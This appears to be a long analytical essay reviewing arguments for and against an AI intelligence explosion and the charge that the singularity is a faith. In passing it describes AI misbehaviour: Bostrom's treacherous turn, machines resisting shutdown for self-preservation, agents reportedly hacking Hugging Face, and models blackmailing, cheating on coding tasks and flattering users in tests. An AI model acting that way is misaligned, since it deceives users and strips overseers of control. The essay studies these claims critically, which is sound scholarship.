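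Torres had found the right difference. A sceptic may fairly ask for a reason to treat AI as an exception to the usual pattern, and this is one. But the reply establishes less than Torres suggested. A feedback loop can also die away, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. Torres also stated that software could already design software better than people can, but in 2017 that could have been true only of narrow tasks. Torres admitted that nobody knows how probable an intelligence explosion is. In the surveys Torres cited, experts thought human-level AI almost certain by 2100, but those surveys did not cover what would happen after it arrived.

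In the 2024 article, Shermer argues from history that both utopians and dystopians imagine a future unlike anything the past has produced. Yet he also repeats, without objection, Kurzweil's claim that the world changed more in the past century than in the previous thousand centuries. If that is true, someone a hundred years ago who expected the future to resemble the past would have been badly wrong.

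Shermer has a stronger case for a narrower claim, that technological change has so far been slow enough for people to debate it and put checks in place. Even the Industrial Revolution took generations. But people did all the research, trained the engineers and persuaded the customers, which limited how fast change could happen. Believers in a runaway expect machines to take over a good part of that work. The historical record is therefore decent evidence about how quickly factories and laws change, but much weaker evidence about software research that is no longer limited by the speed at which people work.

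### Winfield's five ifs

In both 2017 and 2024, Shermer quoted a sentence from a 2014 article by Alan Winfield, a professor of engineering at the University of the West of England in Bristol. Winfield described the disaster as a chain of conditions:

1. People succeed in building AI equivalent to a human.
2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself and produces superintelligent AI.
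4. The superintelligent AI, by accident or from malice, starts to consume resources.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield wrote that if all five conditions hold, "we may well have a problem", but he judged the risk improbable, though not impossible. Shermer took this to mean that the apocalypse would be prevented if any one of the conditions failed.

Winfield did not give probabilities for the steps, and the conclusion depends on them. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is 59 per cent. The chain has an even chance when each step is about 87 per cent likely. So someone who finds every step probable may still think the disaster improbable, but the number of steps alone does not show that it is.

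Only the first three steps concern the runaway. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent; if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 73 per cent. Even these three steps do not quite amount to the runaway Good imagined, because an AI might take many decades to improve itself into a superintelligence.

Each probability in the multiplication must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 50 per cent chance, and gives superintelligence a 90 per cent chance if human-level AI comes. The chance of both is 50 per cent times 90 per cent, or 45 per cent. Now suppose they estimate the chance of superintelligence directly and, consistently, answer 45 per cent. If they then multiply this by the 50 per cent for human-level AI, they get 22.5 per cent, half the correct figure, because they have counted their doubt about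 human-level AI twice.

The mistake is easiest to make at the last step. Most people feel sure they could switch off a computer, but they are thinking of the computers they know. The chain requires the probability of failing to switch off a machine that is already far more intelligent than its owners and has begun to take resources. That probability could be much higher.

A single chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. Winfield's AI has to understand itself fully, but engineers improve neural networks today without fully understanding them, and an AI system might do the same by trial and error. If the first three steps have a 50 per cent chance each, removing the second raises their combined chance from 12.5 to 25 per cent. The improvement might also come from many AI researchers working on a successor, as Chan and colleagues suppose, none of which matches a human in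 everything. If there were three independent routes to superintelligence, each with a 12.5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 33 per cent (1 − 0.875³). Real routes are not independent, since a shortage of chips would obstruct most of them at once, so the total is lower, though never below the chance of the most likely route.

Anyone can also lengthen such a chain by splitting its steps. Someone could divide Winfield's first step into better chips, better algorithms and enough money, give each 50 per cent, and cut the answer to a quarter of what it was without learning anything about AI.

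### The record of apocalypses

Shermer ended the 2017 column by observing that every apocalyptic prediction so far has failed. The longer article opens with a list of threats that people have called existential, including nuclear war, overpopulation, asteroid strikes, nanotechnology, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump.

The recorded success rate for predictions of human extinction must be zero, whether the dangers were slight or severe, because nobody would be left to record a success. If humanity had faced ten independent dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would have survived all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and each time the survivors could truthfully have reported that no such prediction had ever come true. The success rate therefore cannot show how good the forecasters were, although humanity's long survival may still be some evidence that the dangers were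 small.

The tally means more for lesser disasters, because people would have survived the famines and resource wars that some writers predicted, and could have written about them. The failure of those forecasts is therefore evidence against the methods behind them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) develops this kind of argument at length. It describes a long run of popular predictions that industrial technology is about to end civilisation, and looks for a social pattern that would explain why they keep appearing. But it also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged separately from the trend.

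The argument hardly applies to the runaway in any case. An intelligence explosion that did not kill everyone would leave plenty of witnesses, and the relevant record is that of forecasts about AI rather than about the end of the world.

### Drives and feelings

The rest of Shermer's case concerns catastrophe, and much of it rests on his claim that the analogy between human and artificial intelligence is false. He had made the point in a short piece for the website Edge, applying it to both utopians and dystopians. He argues that natural selection gave us emotions as shortcuts, such as anger to make us defend ourselves and fear to make us flee, because a brain small enough to pass through the birth canal cannot calculate every danger in time. A machine, he says, does not need these shortcuts, and nobody except perhaps a terrorist would have a reason to program them in.

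Shermer also cites the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker suggested that AI might just as naturally develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

Torres replied that AI safety researchers make the same point about false analogies and constantly warn one another not to attribute human psychology to machines. They worry that a mind with a quite different structure may behave in ways nobody can predict, but they do not expect it to be evil. Torres compared humans to ants on a building site. The builders don't hate the ants, but they want houses there and have bulldozers. The comparison holds only if greater intelligence would give a machine similar power over the physical world, which is open to dispute.

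In the longer 2017 article Shermer also quoted Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence. This is true, but it isn't reassuring in the way Pinker intended, because it also means that intelligence doesn't come with good goals.

Shermer himself reports the best answer to the argument about drives. In the 2024 article he summarises the film-maker James Barrat, who reasons that a machine with almost any goal will try to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. On this view, self-preservation follows from having a task and being able to plan, and needs no evolutionary history. None of Shermer's seven reasons deals with this argument directly.

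Shermer takes his argument about feelings from the science writer Michael Chorost. In this argument, a machine without feelings cannot want anything, so it will not act against us. Once it does want things, it will be subject to rewards and punishments, including ours, and will have to develop a moral sense to get on in a world that people dominate. Shermer supports the second point with the philosopher Peter Singer's image of reason as an escalator, in which someone who begins to reason about their own interests finds it hard to stop before reaching the interests of others. By this reasoning, machines that have to bargain with people would also come to consider people's interests.

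Torres called the first half of this the article's most egregious error. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged open will wreck a street without feeling anything, and a heat-seeking missile, in an example Torres took from Häggström, needs no emotions to hit its target. A system can steer towards a result whether or not "want" is the right word for it. The second half assumes that people are strong enough to punish a machine that misbehaves, but the worry is about a machine they are no longer strong enough to punish. It also assumes that knowing something is wrong is enough to prevent it, which human history does not support.

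A lack of feelings or wishes would not slow a runaway. An AI system without them could still do research because a company had told it to, and that research could still produce a better AI system.

### Testing and switching off

Shermer also borrows Pinker's claim that the doomsday scenarios are self-refuting because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but so dim that it causes havoc through a simple misunderstanding.

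Torres countered that it is difficult to say what we want. A passenger who tells a self-driving car only to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and in trouble with the police. The full instruction would need many more conditions, and philosophers have failed to agree on what people should value in 2,500 years of trying. Torres thought that getting 90 per cent of our values right might not help, just as dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not reach someone who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted. But nobody has shown that values behave like telephone numbers, and people with somewhat different values often live together quite well. Pinker's challenge about misunderstanding is fair in the case of the car, since a more intelligent car would know what the passenger meant, but it does not address a system that understands its designers perfectly and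 has learned to pursue something else.

The remaining defence is that people would notice and turn the machine off. Shermer quotes Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google, who asked whether Musk and Hawking didn't think humans would do that. He also cites the "big red button", an off switch that Google's DeepMind had been working on. In 2024 he added that even Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would come with road signs. But Bostrom used the phrase for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to get away with it, so the turn would come without warning.

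More importantly, the defence depends on the argument about small steps. In the 2017 column, Shermer reasoned that because AI had developed more slowly than predicted, there would be time to build in checks at each stage. But the past pace would no longer be a guide in a runaway, so he has to rule one out before he can promise that time. Torres calculated that a simulated brain running at computer speed could do the eight years of work for a doctorate in under five minutes.

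Not all believers expect anything so abrupt. Chan and colleagues estimate that software progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast as it is today, and somebody would surely notice in that time. The 2026 incidents involving AI agents make it harder to assume that people would notice promptly. The journalist Jesse Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not know its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Amodei's call for a legal speed limit also suggests that noticing a runaway would not be enough to stop it.

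Torres also complained that Shermer's division into utopians and dystopians misdescribes the people concerned. Kurzweil has expressed serious worries about superintelligence, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both described how wonderful a well-designed one could be. Torres added that nobody was in a position to assert that AI "is not an existential threat". This is a sceptic's objection, and it is sound, because Shermer denies the threat in his title when his evidence supports at most a doubt. The contents page of *Skeptic*'s *Volume 22 Number 2*, however, lists the article under a question, "Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?"

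### Shermer's questions in 2026

On the podcast in August 2026, Wright argued that the AI revolution may be moving much faster than most people realise, and that recursive self-improvement could speed it up further. According to the episode summary, Shermer pressed him on whether an AI understands what it says, whether it could be conscious, why a superintelligence would seek power, and whether human extinction is a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism". Shermer had asked versions of the first and third questions in 2012 and 2017. None of the four questions is about whether the self-improvement Wright described would accelerate.

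Pinker was the guest on 27 November, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Four days earlier he had published an essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in the online magazine *Quillette* on "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The podcast summary again includes the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, along with the question of where the precise-sounding estimates of our odds of extinction come from. The second question is a good one for the believers, and it applies equally to any percentages a sceptic attaches to Winfield's chain.

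Another of the episode's questions, what "superintelligence" means, does bear on the runaway. Pinker has objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that his argument doesn't require intelligence in that sense. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he wrote, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass us. If he is right, machines will become more intelligent than people, but they could do so at the pace of Shermer's cars.

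## The charge that the singularity is a faith, not a science

Shermer once remarked that the singularity sounds like a religion, and other critics have made this their main objection. The charge usually combines three claims: that the forecast includes things that religions promise, such as eternal life and a coming day when everything changes; that people believe it out of hope or fear rather than because of evidence; and that nobody can test it. The forecast could still come true even if all three claims were right, but it isn't science if nobody can test it.

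### The cult and the urban legend

The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he was, in his own words, the "token skeptic". In *Singularity Schtick*, a later blog post for Scientific American, he called the movement a cult and repeated the nickname "rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. The *New York Times* had just published a long, admiring article about Kurzweil, which listed his eminent supporters and reported that he meant to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his dead father. Horgan replied that he knew clever, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

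Horgan's evidence against the forecast itself came from biology. Kurzweil had argued that the brain is far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that the first draft of the human genome had led to few medical advances in ten years. This is good evidence that medicine will not overcome death soon. It is a weaker argument about AI, for the same reason as Shermer's roundworm example, since engineers may not need to understand the brain.

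Horgan (2025) wrote in *The Singularity Cult* that by October 2025 the movement he had once found funny scared him. ChatGPT had taken him by surprise, and some of the world's richest men had come to believe in a version of the singularity while growing close to President Trump. He cited Altman, who had said that climate change would not be particularly hard to deal with once we had a powerful superintelligence. Horgan still doubted the forecast, noting that cancer, mental illness and the nature of consciousness were as intractable as in 2008. But the people who believed it had become more influential. A bad forecast does harm long before its date if these believers put off dealing with a real problem because they expect a machine to solve it.

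In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, published by Edge in 2015, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the singularity resembles an urban legend because it combines a certain scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. He added that a few famous converts make it hard to dismiss. Dennett thought the story distracted us from a nearer danger, that we would hand over authority to machines that are "basically clueless" outside their narrow tasks and lose our own skills in the process.

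Dennett's two marks, plausibility and the power to make us shudder, help to explain why a story spreads, but true stories can have them too. Dennett himself warned that we depend on the internet so heavily that if it crashed we could destroy society within days, and that this could happen at any time. His warning has both marks, and he evidently didn't think either was a reason to doubt it.

### Bringsjord's argument

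The most careful version of the charge is by Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, gave an outline. With Paul Bello, they published the full argument under the same title as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). Fideism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* entry, is the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it. The argument runs:

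1. The singularity is an event that is weighty, unseen and remote in time, as the miracles of Christianity are. (Bringsjord and his co-authors do not claim that it is supernatural.) They take belief in it to mean the belief that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century.
2. There are three possible bases for such a belief. A rationalist has a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist has perceived the thing directly, and may reason onwards from there. Anyone who believes without either basis is a fideist.
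3. Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so the belief has to rest on an argument. The best one available is Chalmers's, with its three premises. It is valid, which leaves the premises to examine.
4. The first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is not certain. One can suppose without contradiction that human minds do something no ordinary computer can do, and nobody has ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt.
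5. Observation doesn't make the premise evident either. In 2012 a sharp toddler was better at conversation than any machine, and no machine could take a mathematical specification and write the sort of program that beginners write in class.
6. The premises are not even probable. Someone who says that machines will exceed human intelligence ought to know what the difference would consist in, and greater speed alone is not enough. The three co-authors searched the literature for an account of the difference and found none.
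7. So those who believe in the singularity are fideists.

They add that this "in no way implies" that the forecast is false, since people can believe true things on faith.

Steps 4 and 5 set a standard that hardly any forecast could meet, because new technology is never certain in advance and nobody can see it before it exists. Vinge made this point in a reply printed after the chapter. He wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

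The standard in step 2 is also too lenient in one respect, because the premises' probabilities multiply, as in Winfield's chain. Three premises that are each 60 per cent likely give the conclusion only a 22 per cent chance, so someone could meet the standard for rational belief while believing something that is probably false. Someone who openly gives the singularity a 22 per cent chance is not showing faith in it.

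The observations in step 5 were fair in 2012, but the situation has since reversed. Even then, Vinge thought the programming problem looked solvable. AI systems now hold long conversations and write most of the code at the companies that develop them, so anyone who accepted step 5 as evidence against the first premise should now count the same kind of evidence in the premise's favour. This evidence does not show whether improvement would accelerate.

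That leaves the demand in step 6 for an account of what superhuman intelligence would be. Vinge offered a minimal account with his weak superhumanity, a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, and then runs much faster. People can also recognise an improvement without being able to explain it, as farmers did when they bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. But a farmer who promised that yields would double every year would have needed to know much more, and a believer in a runaway makes a similar promise. The demand therefore has more force against Chalmers's third premise than against his first, which is the chapter's main target.

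The label is doubtful too. A commenter in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that a lack of evidence doesn't make someone a fideist, because a fideist thinks faith doesn't need reason. Good and Chalmers offered reasons, so if their reasoning is poor, they are mistaken rather than fideists.

### Religious hopes and commercial interests

Scholars of religion have compared the two kinds of belief more closely. Geraci and Robinson, in the journal *Zygon*, summarise Geraci's earlier finding that the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In the same journal, Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose bestsellers told American Christians that the last days were near. Beth Singler has studied online communities that are openly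 atheist and deride religion but keep using its stories and images.

Most of the resemblance to religion comes from one version of the forecast, the one that promises immortality. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, separates this version, in which people merge with technology and overcome ageing and disease, from a singularity of artificial superintelligence. Predictions that AI will kill everyone also resemble a day of judgement, but Good's argument about machines that design machines does not depend on the outcome being either paradise or catastrophe.

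A resemblance in content also can't show that a prediction is false. Alchemists' hope of turning one element into another was steeped in mysticism, yet physicists have been able to do it since the early 20th century. The resemblance can, however, weaken one argument for the forecast. If people tend to produce stories of a coming transformation whether or not one is coming, widespread belief in such a story is poor evidence for it. Horgan makes the same point in his remark about Catholics and Buddhists.

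Motives raise a similar problem, and both sides have them. Horgan suspected that Kurzweil might no longer believe his own predictions and was repeating them to sell books, lectures and health supplements. The novelist Ted Chiang traced the fear of superintelligence to Silicon Valley. Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the idea came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Chalmers and Hawking had endorsed it before the technology tycoons did. If he is right, commercial interest cannot explain the idea's origin, though it may help explain who repeats it now.

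Scepticism about superintelligence can also serve political and commercial interests. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered how people might promote doubts about superintelligence for political ends. He thought most existing scepticism was honest, but that companies profiting from AI had a reason to play down its dangers to avoid regulation, as other industries had done with tobacco and global warming. He argued that uncertainty about superintelligence would make this tactic easy to use.

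The same company may want investors to believe that its systems will soon be immensely powerful and legislators to believe that they are under control. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* also attributes a political motive to believers, arguing that talk of superintelligence does "very intentional political work" while governments focus on speculative future systems. So even a warning can benefit the company that issues it. Almost any statement about AI serves somebody's interest, so rejecting every such statement would rule out nearly everything written on the subject.

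### Dated and undated forecasts

The philosopher Karl Popper made testability the mark of a scientific claim. By this standard the various singularity forecasts differ a great deal.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. The earlier date is easier to check. If skilled people can still do many kinds of intellectual work in January 2030 that no AI can, he will have been wrong. People might disagree about which kinds of work count, but Kurzweil reduced the room for dispute in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test, under agreed rules, by 2029.

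The prediction for 2045 is looser because it involves an irreversible transformation of human life and people merging with their machines. It would clearly have failed if, in 2046, people still aged and thought as they do now and research went on at a familiar pace. In a less clear case, a determined defender could point to brain implants, or even phones, and say the merger was well under way. Altman and Clark have already shown how early someone can announce a singularity if the definition is loose enough. But the law of accelerating returns could fail long before 2045, for instance if the amount of computing a dollar buys stopped growing for a decade.

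No observation could contradict the claim that superintelligence will come eventually, because it could always still come later. The opposite claim, that no machine will ever surpass us, does better on Popper's test because a single machine would refute it, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Chalmers's "within centuries" does set a limit, but nobody now alive will live to see whether it is met.

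A forecast without a date can still be testable if it includes a condition. Under the software argument, progress should speed up if AI takes over all the research. If that happened and progress didn't speed up, the prediction would have failed, whatever the year. Researchers can test part of the argument sooner by measuring r, the returns to research. The charge that nobody can test the singularity therefore applies to the claim that it will happen eventually, but not to the version that Chan and colleagues defend.

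Attaching a percentage to a forecast doesn't make it testable. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay about estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but there are no such records for superintelligence, and a forecaster who puts the chance at 20 per cent can claim to have been right whatever happens.

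### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The sharpest recent dispute about testing concerns predictions of catastrophe. It began with critics of the company Mechanize, who say that its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied for the company by attacking the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods produce AI with strange goals, and that such AI will kill everyone as a side effect once it is powerful enough.

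Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory of how AI systems learn that makes predictions about current AI as well as future superintelligences. They wrote that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares had cited present-day models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users to excess, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize replied that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, so it supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. It also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because a model trained to seem friendly would seem so whatever its goals. It compared this to suspecting a colleague who brings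 home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

A writer called S.K. reposted the essay on LessWrong with objections inserted between the paragraphs. S.K. objected that a fixation on spirals, which GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown, is not a human drive, and that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the demand for empirical evidence altogether and said Yudkowsky had long ago answered people who accept only one form of evidence.

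That last reply concedes too much, because an argument about what training does to a machine is an argument about the world. S.K.'s point about models that are too weak to rebel is better, but it also limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can claim. If friendly behaviour now tells us little because every theory predicts it, it does not weaken their case, but bad behaviour cannot strengthen their case much either unless they say beforehand how often they expect it. Suppose their theory implies that a model will misbehave in 10 per cent of some set of tests, and the rival theory implies 1 per cent. Each misbehaviour then favours their theory by ten to one, and each good result favours the rival by only 1.1 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so about 24 good results in separate tests would cancel one bad one. Treating the two kinds of evidence unequally is reasonable, provided that somebody has stated the percentages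 in advance.

The Mechanize essay has a similar difficulty. It predicts that people will keep AI safe through testing and repair, as they do with cars and aeroplanes, because AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this method fails once an AI can defeat us. Both sides can expect repairs to work until then, so the success of repairs so far cannot show which side is right. But they disagree about whether there will be time to learn at the intermediate levels. That depends partly on how fast AI improves, so measuring whether its improvement is running away would help to settle the argument before a disaster does.

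### Whether it is a legitimate subject

Some critics think that the subject doesn't deserve this much attention. Eden, a computer scientist who runs a small London think tank called the Sapience Project, complained that these critics were trying to "delegitimise" the debate instead of answering the arguments. He cited an American think tank that had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". In his view, much of the ridicule was aimed at the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, a story that nearly everyone who writes seriously about superintelligence rejects.

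Eden had tried to provide a proper debate. He organised sessions at two European philosophy conferences in 2009 and 2010, then co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, in which opponents wrote short replies to most of the essays. Bringsjord's chapter is in a section headed "Skepticism". On the publisher's page for the book, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter welcomed the singularity as a "scientifically acceptable topic" at last.

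Acceptance of this kind shows that scholars can discuss the subject carefully, but it doesn't show that the idea is scientific, since theology also has conferences and peer-reviewed journals. Despite his complaint, Eden conceded that accounts of the singularity disagree about its causes, its timing and even whether it is an event or a period, and that this casts doubt on whether the idea is coherent. He responded by defining it by three features: superintelligence, acceleration, and a break in history beyond which we cannot foresee events. The third feature makes the singularity harder to treat as a scientific hypothesis, because a forecaster who says that we cannot foresee events after a certain point has made no prediction about them.

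Acceleration and superintelligence are more promising, but to test either one, researchers need a way to measure a machine's intelligence. Eden listed this among the open questions. IQ tests were designed for people. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a more general measure, which scores an agent on how well it does across many environments, but it depends on a mathematical quantity that is hard, if not impossible, to establish in practice. Without an agreed measure, critics can dismiss each new ability as a trivial application of old technology, and believers can call it a step towards superintelligence.

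## Objections from what intelligence is and how it acts in the world

Several sceptics think believers in the singularity have a mistaken idea of what intelligence is. If computers only imitate thought, or if intelligence is not a single thing that can grow, a better way of measuring it would not fix the forecast. Others accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that this would transform the world quickly.

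### Imitation and the real thing

The day after Chalmers's 2009 lecture in New York, Pigliucci criticised it on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers did not define his terms and let almost anything count as a defeater, which reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". A reader who had found a recording replied that Chalmers did define his terms. In the article he published the following year, Chalmers restricted what counts as a defeater.

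Pigliucci also argued that AI researchers had little to show for decades of work, probably because human intelligence "may not be algorithmic", at least not in the way computer programs are. Machines already calculated far faster than people but were nowhere near intelligent, he argued, so they must lack something other than speed. When sympathisers of Chalmers accused Pigliucci of believing in a mystical life force, he answered that he thought intelligence was the work of a physical brain, but that brains are not much like computers.

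He was right that speed is not enough. His evidence that intelligence isn't algorithmic was the lack of progress in AI. But programs that learn from examples, which are still algorithms, now do many things that only people could do in 2009.

*Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, an essay in the same issue of *Skeptic* as Shermer's and Graves's articles, distinguishes two meanings of "artificial". Artificial light is real light, whereas artificial grass is an imitation that people can play sport on but that may lack other qualities of grass. According to the essay, the founders of AI set out in 1956 to make real intelligence, but the field has mostly produced imitations. The essay argues that real artificial intelligence is not impossible in the way that a perpetual-motion machine is, but may be about as practical as a crewed mission to the surface of the sun.

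Believers often answer that the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without copying the way birds fly. The comparison works because we judge flying by its result. Some imitations don't produce the result of the thing they imitate, as when a computer model of a storm produces no rain. But a program that imitates a person multiplying 17 by 23 and gets 391 has the right answer. Research is like multiplication because it produces information, such as a proof, a design or a program. If an AI finds a way to train its successor with half the computing power, the method works whether or not the AI understood it.

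A runaway therefore requires machines that are good at research, but not necessarily conscious. A sceptic can still argue that machines will never do research well without whatever they lack, but that is a testable claim about performance, and it already looks wrong for some kinds of research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists AI systems that have found faster ways of multiplying matrices, improved the circuits of chips in production and written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Much of the list relies on companies' accounts of their own systems. However, many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so people can verify these proofs without assuming that the machine understands them. Engineers built these systems without a theory of how a brain does mathematics.

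Consciousness matters much more to Kurzweil's hope of escaping death than to a runaway, since surviving as an unconscious copy would be worth little. Shermer's story about Watson, which won a quiz without knowing it had won, therefore counts mainly against that hope.

### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, from whom Shermer borrowed the idea of protopia, made a different objection. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that the fear of a superhuman AI arriving soon depends on five assumptions, none of which had any evidence behind it:

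- AI is already becoming smarter than people, and exponentially so.
- It will be a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
- Engineers can reproduce human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence has no upper limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly's main complaint is that people imagine intelligence as a ladder, with mice on a low rung, humans on a higher one and machines about to climb past them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and zoologists have no scale on which to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Kelly expects engineers to create hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal appeared, rather than to a nuclear explosion.

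Kelly is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't require one. If a system did better than the best people at almost every task on a long list, we could call it more capable without deciding how much each task should count. Kelly thinks this cannot happen because every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. That is true of designs with equal resources, but a modern phone, though a general-purpose machine, does arithmetic faster than a 1970s pocket calculator because it has vastly more circuitry.

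One can also accept Kelly's premise and reach a different conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's university website, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which no single scale can measure. On this view, a machine may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Neither the mistakes alone nor a few superhuman feats would show whether it had outstanding general intelligence.

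Hutter and Legg's measure does give a single number, an average across tasks in which simpler tasks count for more. Genewein and co-authors, including both Hutter and Legg, use the measure only as a rough guide and expect real systems to have uneven abilities. An average hides this unevenness. If all tasks counted equally, a system that scored 50 per cent on every task would get the same mark as one that scored 100 per cent on half of them and zero on the rest.

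Uneven ability gives sceptics a better argument than Kelly's own. If AI research takes ten skills and a machine has nine, people must still supply the tenth, and their speed limits the whole process. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computers. But nothing in Kelly's account suggests that these skills are beyond a machine.

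A runaway does not need most of the items on Kelly's list. Machines would not have to think as we do, and Kelly himself calls the strangeness of their thinking their chief asset. Intelligence could also have a limit, as long as that limit was well above human level, though Kelly asks how we know it isn't exactly where we are.

Kelly, who doubted claims of exponential growth, asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI itself, and not just the resources spent on it, was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. It isn't evidence for one, since progress of that kind would slow down as soon as the inputs stopped growing exponentially.

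Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading the literature and thinking hard, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Kelly argues that people or machines trying to create better minds will also need data, experiments, and trial and error. He is right, although the delays should be shorter than in medicine because most AI experiments run on computers.

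Although Kelly calls the idea a myth, he ends by conceding that he might be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", which is doubt in Truzzi's sense. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed that the singularity was not imminent but found Kelly's arguments unconvincing. It said that machines would almost certainly surpass us eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes.

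### Thinking faster and thinking better

The AI researcher Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, combines these two positions. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway. He set aside objections about consciousness and creativity because they apply to AI in general, and looked for reasons why machine intelligence would not take off.

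Vinge's fast-thinking dog would be unlikely to play chess at any speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses a thought experiment to separate a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Imagine a society of simulated people in a simulated world where everything keeps doubling in speed. The inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down if they can see it. To outside observers, events in the simulation become too fast to follow, although nobody in it has become any cleverer.

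The outcome is different if only the thinkers speed up. They can think for longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but the observations seem to them to arrive more slowly. An AI researcher that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would wait what felt like almost three years for the result of a one-day experiment. Hutter suspected that anyone can do only so much with limited information, which is close to Kelly's point about thinkism. Speed would help most in work that is largely thought, such as mathematics.

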